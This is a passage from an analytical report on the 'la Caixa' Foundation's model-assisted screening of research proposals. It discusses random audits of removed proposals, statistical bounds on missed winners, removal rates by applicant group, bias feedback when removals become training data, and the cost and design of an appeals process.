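For that audit, a computer randomly picks proposals whose removal was confirmed and puts them into full peer review. The specialists must not be able to tell which proposals these are, since they would probably give a proposal a lower score if they knew that two colleagues had already rejected it. The funder can tell all its specialists that the pool includes some audit cases without saying which. It should also announce the audit in the rules of the call and let audited proposals compete for funding, because it can hardly let a removal stand once the scores show that it was wrong.

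Applicants whose proposals weren't audited are harder to treat fairly. If 3 of the 15 removed proposals in the audit turn out to be sound, about 12 of the other 61 probably are too, but the funder doesn't know which. At "la Caixa", full peer review runs until April, which is too late to start again with all 61. The funder should decide before the audit what error rate would lead it to act and what it would then offer, such as an invitation to reapply.

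Planting proposals is a cheaper way to estimate how often reviewers miss good work. The funder takes old proposals that scored well, rewrites them in unusual language, and mixes them in with the proposals the model flagged. If reviewers fail to overrule the model on 6 of 20 planted proposals, the estimated miss rate is 30 percent, with a 95 percent range of 12 to 54 percent. Longtime committee members may recognise a past winner, and the rewriting can introduce real faults. The original applicants have to agree to the reuse. Reviewers deserve to know that some proposals are planted, and the funder should never use the results to punish anyone, or reviewers will protect themselves by overruling every flag.

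Mixing unflagged proposals from the current call in with the flagged ones avoids the deception. But they are easier to recognise as sound than proposals the model wrongly flagged, so this method probably overestimates reviewers' accuracy.

Where the programme's usual specialists share the committee's tastes, their scores can't reveal those tastes. For proposals that use unusual language, the funder should therefore add a specialist from the applicant's own field.

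### How many removals a funder has to audit

A clean audit is less reassuring than it sounds. If each removed proposal has the same chance p of winning funding, the chance that none of n audited proposals wins is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For a quick estimate, divide 3 by n.

| Removals audited | Upper bound if none wins | Upper bound if one wins |
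| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 76 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 258 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

If 20 removed proposals are audited and none wins funding, the true share of removed proposals that would win could still be about 14 percent. In 2025, 5.3 percent of the proposals that had full peer review won funding, so such an audit would not show that removed proposals are worse than average.

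Auditing 76 proposals, as many as the Foundation removed that year, and finding no winners lowers the bound to about 4 percent. That is close to the average success rate and twice the 2 percent rescue threshold in the earlier example. If all 76 removed proposals went to full peer review and none won, the funder would know it had lost no winners that year, but it would still need the bound to estimate what to expect from the same process in other years. Lowering the bound to 2 percent takes 149 audits with no winners.

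The 2022 trial found one winner among 86 removed proposals, which puts the upper bound on the share of winners at 5.4 percent. That result alone barely shows that the removed proposals were worse than average. The wider group of 216 proposals that at least one model had flagged also contained only one winner, which lowers the bound to 2.2 percent. This makes it much more likely that the flags pick out proposals with poor chances, but it doesn't measure how well the reviewers choose among them.

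Small programmes have to pool audit results from several years. The Foundation removed 258 proposals in its first four live rounds. If it had audited one in five, it would have about 52 results, and even if none were winners, the upper bound would be 5.6 percent. Several small funders could also pool their audits if they used the same procedure, though their models and applicants would differ.

Peer review scores give an estimate sooner than funding decisions, because far more proposals are sound than win funding. If 8 of the 52 audited proposals scored above the cut-off for the programme's bottom class, an estimated 15 percent of removed proposals would be sound, with a range of 7 to 28 percent. Reviewers' scores are noisy, so some of the eight would be above the cut-off by chance, and some sound proposals would fall below it.

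The funder can then estimate recall. Over the four live rounds, 2,324 proposals had full peer review. If 70 percent of them were sound, about 1,627 sound proposals reached review. Adding the roughly 40 sound proposals lost among the removals gives a recall of 1,627 / 1,667, or about 98 percent. Across the audit's range of estimates, recall would be between 96 and 99 percent, which is quite precise for 52 audits.

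High overall recall can hide a serious loss in a small group. If half of the 40 lost proposals used unusual language, and the programme had received only 60 sound proposals of that kind, their recall would be 67 percent. A simple random sample is bad at detecting this. If 16 of 76 removals use unusual language, a sample of 15 will contain about three of them. The funder could instead audit 8 of those 16 and 7 of the other 60, keeping the sample at 15. To estimate totals, it would count each unusual proposal in the sample as two removals and each of the others as about nine.

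### Comparing who gets removed

Comparing removal rates between groups requires no extra reviews, and the "la Caixa" Foundation already publishes some of the data. The figures for 2025 and 2026 showed a higher removal rate for women, but the pattern changes when the Foundation's 2023 results are added to complete the series. The counts below include four proposals that failed the format check in 2024 and the one withdrawal in 2026.

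| Calls | Led by women | Led by men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 and 2024 | 36 of 432 (8.3%) | 72 of 630 (11.4%) |
| 2025 and 2026 | 77 of 667 (11.5%) | 75 of 837 (9.0%) |
| All four | 113 of 1,099 (10.3%) | 147 of 1,467 (10.0%) |

Over four years the rates are nearly equal, which is a good argument for pooling, but the total hides a reversal between the first two years and the last two. A swing this large would happen by chance about one time in fifty, though that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data. Still, annual retraining could change how the models treat a group, so a funder should publish the yearly figures as well as the total.

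There is a larger gap between single organisations and consortia. In 2023 the Foundation removed 34 of 174 proposals from single organisations (19.5 percent) but 29 of 319 from consortia (9.1 percent). A gap this wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Single-organisation proposals may have been weaker. But according to the "la Caixa" Foundation's rules for that year, consortia also fill in an extra part of the form on what each partner contributes. The models may have learned to associate that text with higher scores.

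Of the 140 proposals from single organisations that passed screening, 13 won funding (9.3 percent), compared with 20 of the 290 from consortia (6.9 percent). This hints that screening may have held single organisations to a stricter standard, because the proposals that passed a stricter screen should do better. However, the difference is small enough to be chance, and the average success rate is a poor guide to the quality of proposals close to the cutoff. The Foundation's results pages for later years don't repeat this breakdown. An audit of removed single-organisation proposals would be the most direct test.

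Unequal removal rates are therefore a reason to investigate, but removal rates alone can't prove that the process is fair or unfair. If one group submits better proposals on average, equal rates may mean that reviewers are too hard on it. Only scores for removed proposals can show whether this is happening, so the random audit is useful here too.

The Foundation publishes no comparable figures for language background or institution. A funder could ask applicants to voluntarily state the language in which they did most of their education, and keep the answers from the model and the reviewers. It could sort institutions by size or number of past awards. Figures for small groups can identify individuals, so it may have to wait several years before publishing them. It would also need about 2,300 proposals in each group, or nearly six years of applications at the 2026 level, to have an 80 percent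 chance of detecting a true difference between rates of 9 and 11.5 percent.

### When removals become training data

If the funder adds confirmed removals to the training data as examples of weak proposals, as Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect, a missed proposal does further harm because the next model is trained on it. If 30 percent of reviewed proposals belong in the bottom class, the four live rounds have produced about 700 bottom-class examples with real scores. Adding the 258 removals would make them more than a quarter of the combined total.

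To see how the loop works, suppose a programme gets ten proposals a year in some unusual style, of which five are sound. The model can't distinguish the sound ones from the weak ones, so it flags the same share of both, starting at 50 percent. Every weak proposal gets a bad label, from either a low score or a removal, and so does every sound one that the reviewers miss. The share of the ten that gets bad labels becomes the share the model flags the next year.

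| Sound flagged proposals that reviewers miss | Flags in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 55% | 56% | 56% |
| 60% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| 100% | 50% | 75% | 88% | 100% |

With careful reviewers, the loop nearly stops after one round. If reviewers miss 60 percent of the sound proposals of this kind, the number the programme loses rises from 1.5 a year to 2.1. If they miss all of them, the model ends up flagging the whole group, and its records make it look as if nobody in the group ever writes a good proposal. A real model would move in the same direction, but more slowly, because it also learns from older years.

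Leaving removals out of the training data breaks the loop, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues point out that fewer and fewer weak proposals will reach full peer review, so a model trained only on reviewed proposals will gradually run out of examples of what it is supposed to detect.

The random audit is a better solution. If the funder audits one removal in five, it can leave the other removals out of the training data and count each audited proposal five times, with the score that specialists gave it. The training data then represent all removals without anyone guessing their labels. With only about 16 audits a year, a single score that was high by chance would carry too much weight, so the funder should combine several years here too.

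A funder without an audit could use a removal as an example only if both reviewers named the same scientific flaw, and leave out removals where they merely found the proposal unconvincing. This reduces the damage but still relies on the people who made the original decision.

The Foundation could keep the 546 proposals from 2022 out of training and test every new model on them. They all went through ordinary peer review, so their labels don't depend on the screening. If a new model flags more of the proposals that scored well than the previous model did, or flags the 2022 winner with greater confidence, the developers should find out why before using it. Topics change, so the test set needs replacing every few years. A repeated trial could also provide the new set.

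The flag reviewers in the trial worried that the models would pick up the biases of a small group of peer reviewers who returned every year. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest rotating peer reviewers more often or enlarging the pool, so that each person has less influence on the scores. The pool has grown since then, which should reduce this risk.

### What applicants can do after a removal

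Applicants know things about their proposals that no audit will reveal, such as whether a term that puzzled the reviewers is standard in their field. At "la Caixa" they have had no way to raise these points in an appeal. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call 2023 Informative session*, a presentation for applicants, stated that "No redress or appeal procedure will be admitted!" The foundation's *Rules for Participation* for 2025 still excluded appeals.

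In between, its own staff and their technical partners had argued for the opposite. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say their main concern is that applicants can't contest a removal or resubmit with the reviewers' feedback. They acknowledge that applicants can't appeal against ordinary peer review or the format check either, but argue that screening is different because the reviewers who check flagged proposals read them only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the algorithm.

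The rules have since become stricter. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025) introduced the ban on leading a proposal in the edition after a removal, and the foundation's page for the 2027 call keeps the ban. The foundation will email removed applicants, according to that page, which describes no appeal.

| Remedy | Position at "la Caixa" | Cost of offering it |
| --- | --- | --- |
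| Notice | An email | Almost nothing |
| Reasons | The 2025 rules promise reports only to eligible applicants | A sentence or two per removal |
| Resubmission | No leading role in the next edition | One more application to screen |
| Second look | None in the 2023 and 2025 rules, none described for 2027 | Two more brief checks per appeal |

Applicants who are told only that they were rejected don't learn whether the problem was their methods or their wording. The most useful explanation would be the reviewers' own sentence naming the flaw. Ideally, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues would also tell applicants which changes could reverse the model's flag. Like publishing the algorithm, this risks teaching people to write for the model.

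The ban applies to the heads of all the partner teams as well as the project leader, so removing one consortium can keep five researchers from leading a proposal the next year. They can still take part in proposals led by others.

The Foundation treats researchers whose proposals scored below 5.50 in full peer review the same way, and will raise that limit to 6.00 for the next edition. The policy is consistent and limits the number of weak applications. But a low score is based on at least three full reviews, while a removal is based on two short checks. The ban also makes a wrong removal more harmful, so reviewers should be willing to rescue proposals with a lower chance of winning. If the ban increases the loss from a wrong removal by half, the threshold for rescue in the earlier example falls from a 2 percent chance of winning to 1.3 percent.

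The ban also removes a way to find mistaken rejections. Under the old rules, a researcher whose proposal was removed could resubmit much the same project the next year, and a high score would have suggested that the removal was a mistake. A funder that wants a ban could lift it for anyone who wins an appeal, or apply it only to proposals that had full peer review.

### Whether appeals would use up the time saved

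The usual objection to appeals is that they bring back the work that screening was meant to avoid, which is true if every appeal leads to a full review. If all 76 researchers removed in 2025 had appealed, the reviews would have taken 684 hours, which is all the time that screening saved.

The second check can be as brief as the first. Suppose half of the 76 appeal, two new reviewers spend 20 minutes each on every case, and a third of the appeals succeed. The checks take 25 hours, and the 13 extra full reviews, with three experts each, take another 117. The total is just under a quarter of the roughly 600 hours that screening saved after subtracting the time spent on the original checks. If everyone appealed, it would be a little under half.

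Every rejected applicant might appeal, now that a language model can write an appeal in seconds. The funder could limit appeals to 150 words explaining what the reviewers misread. An engineer, for example, could explain that "fouling" is the normal word for protein building up on a surface. An applicant whose study has no control group would have little to say, but a language model could still make the appeal sound convincing. The new reviewers should therefore check the claim against the original proposal and ignore anything the applicant adds to it.

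In an appeal, who reviews the proposal matters more than how long the review takes. Two more committee veterans may well share the blind spot of the first two. The Foundation already matches applicants with peer reviewers using keywords the applicants choose, and it could use the same system to find an expert in the applicant's field. The new reviewers shouldn't see the earlier votes. There is some time for appeals, because full peer review lasts several months and an applicant who wins an appeal could join a few weeks late.

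Appeals can't replace the random audit. Senior researchers at large institutions are probably more willing to challenge a decision than newcomers who write in a second language and assume the experts were right. If ten people appeal and five succeed, the funder has corrected five mistakes, but it still doesn't know how many it made among the applicants who didn't appeal.
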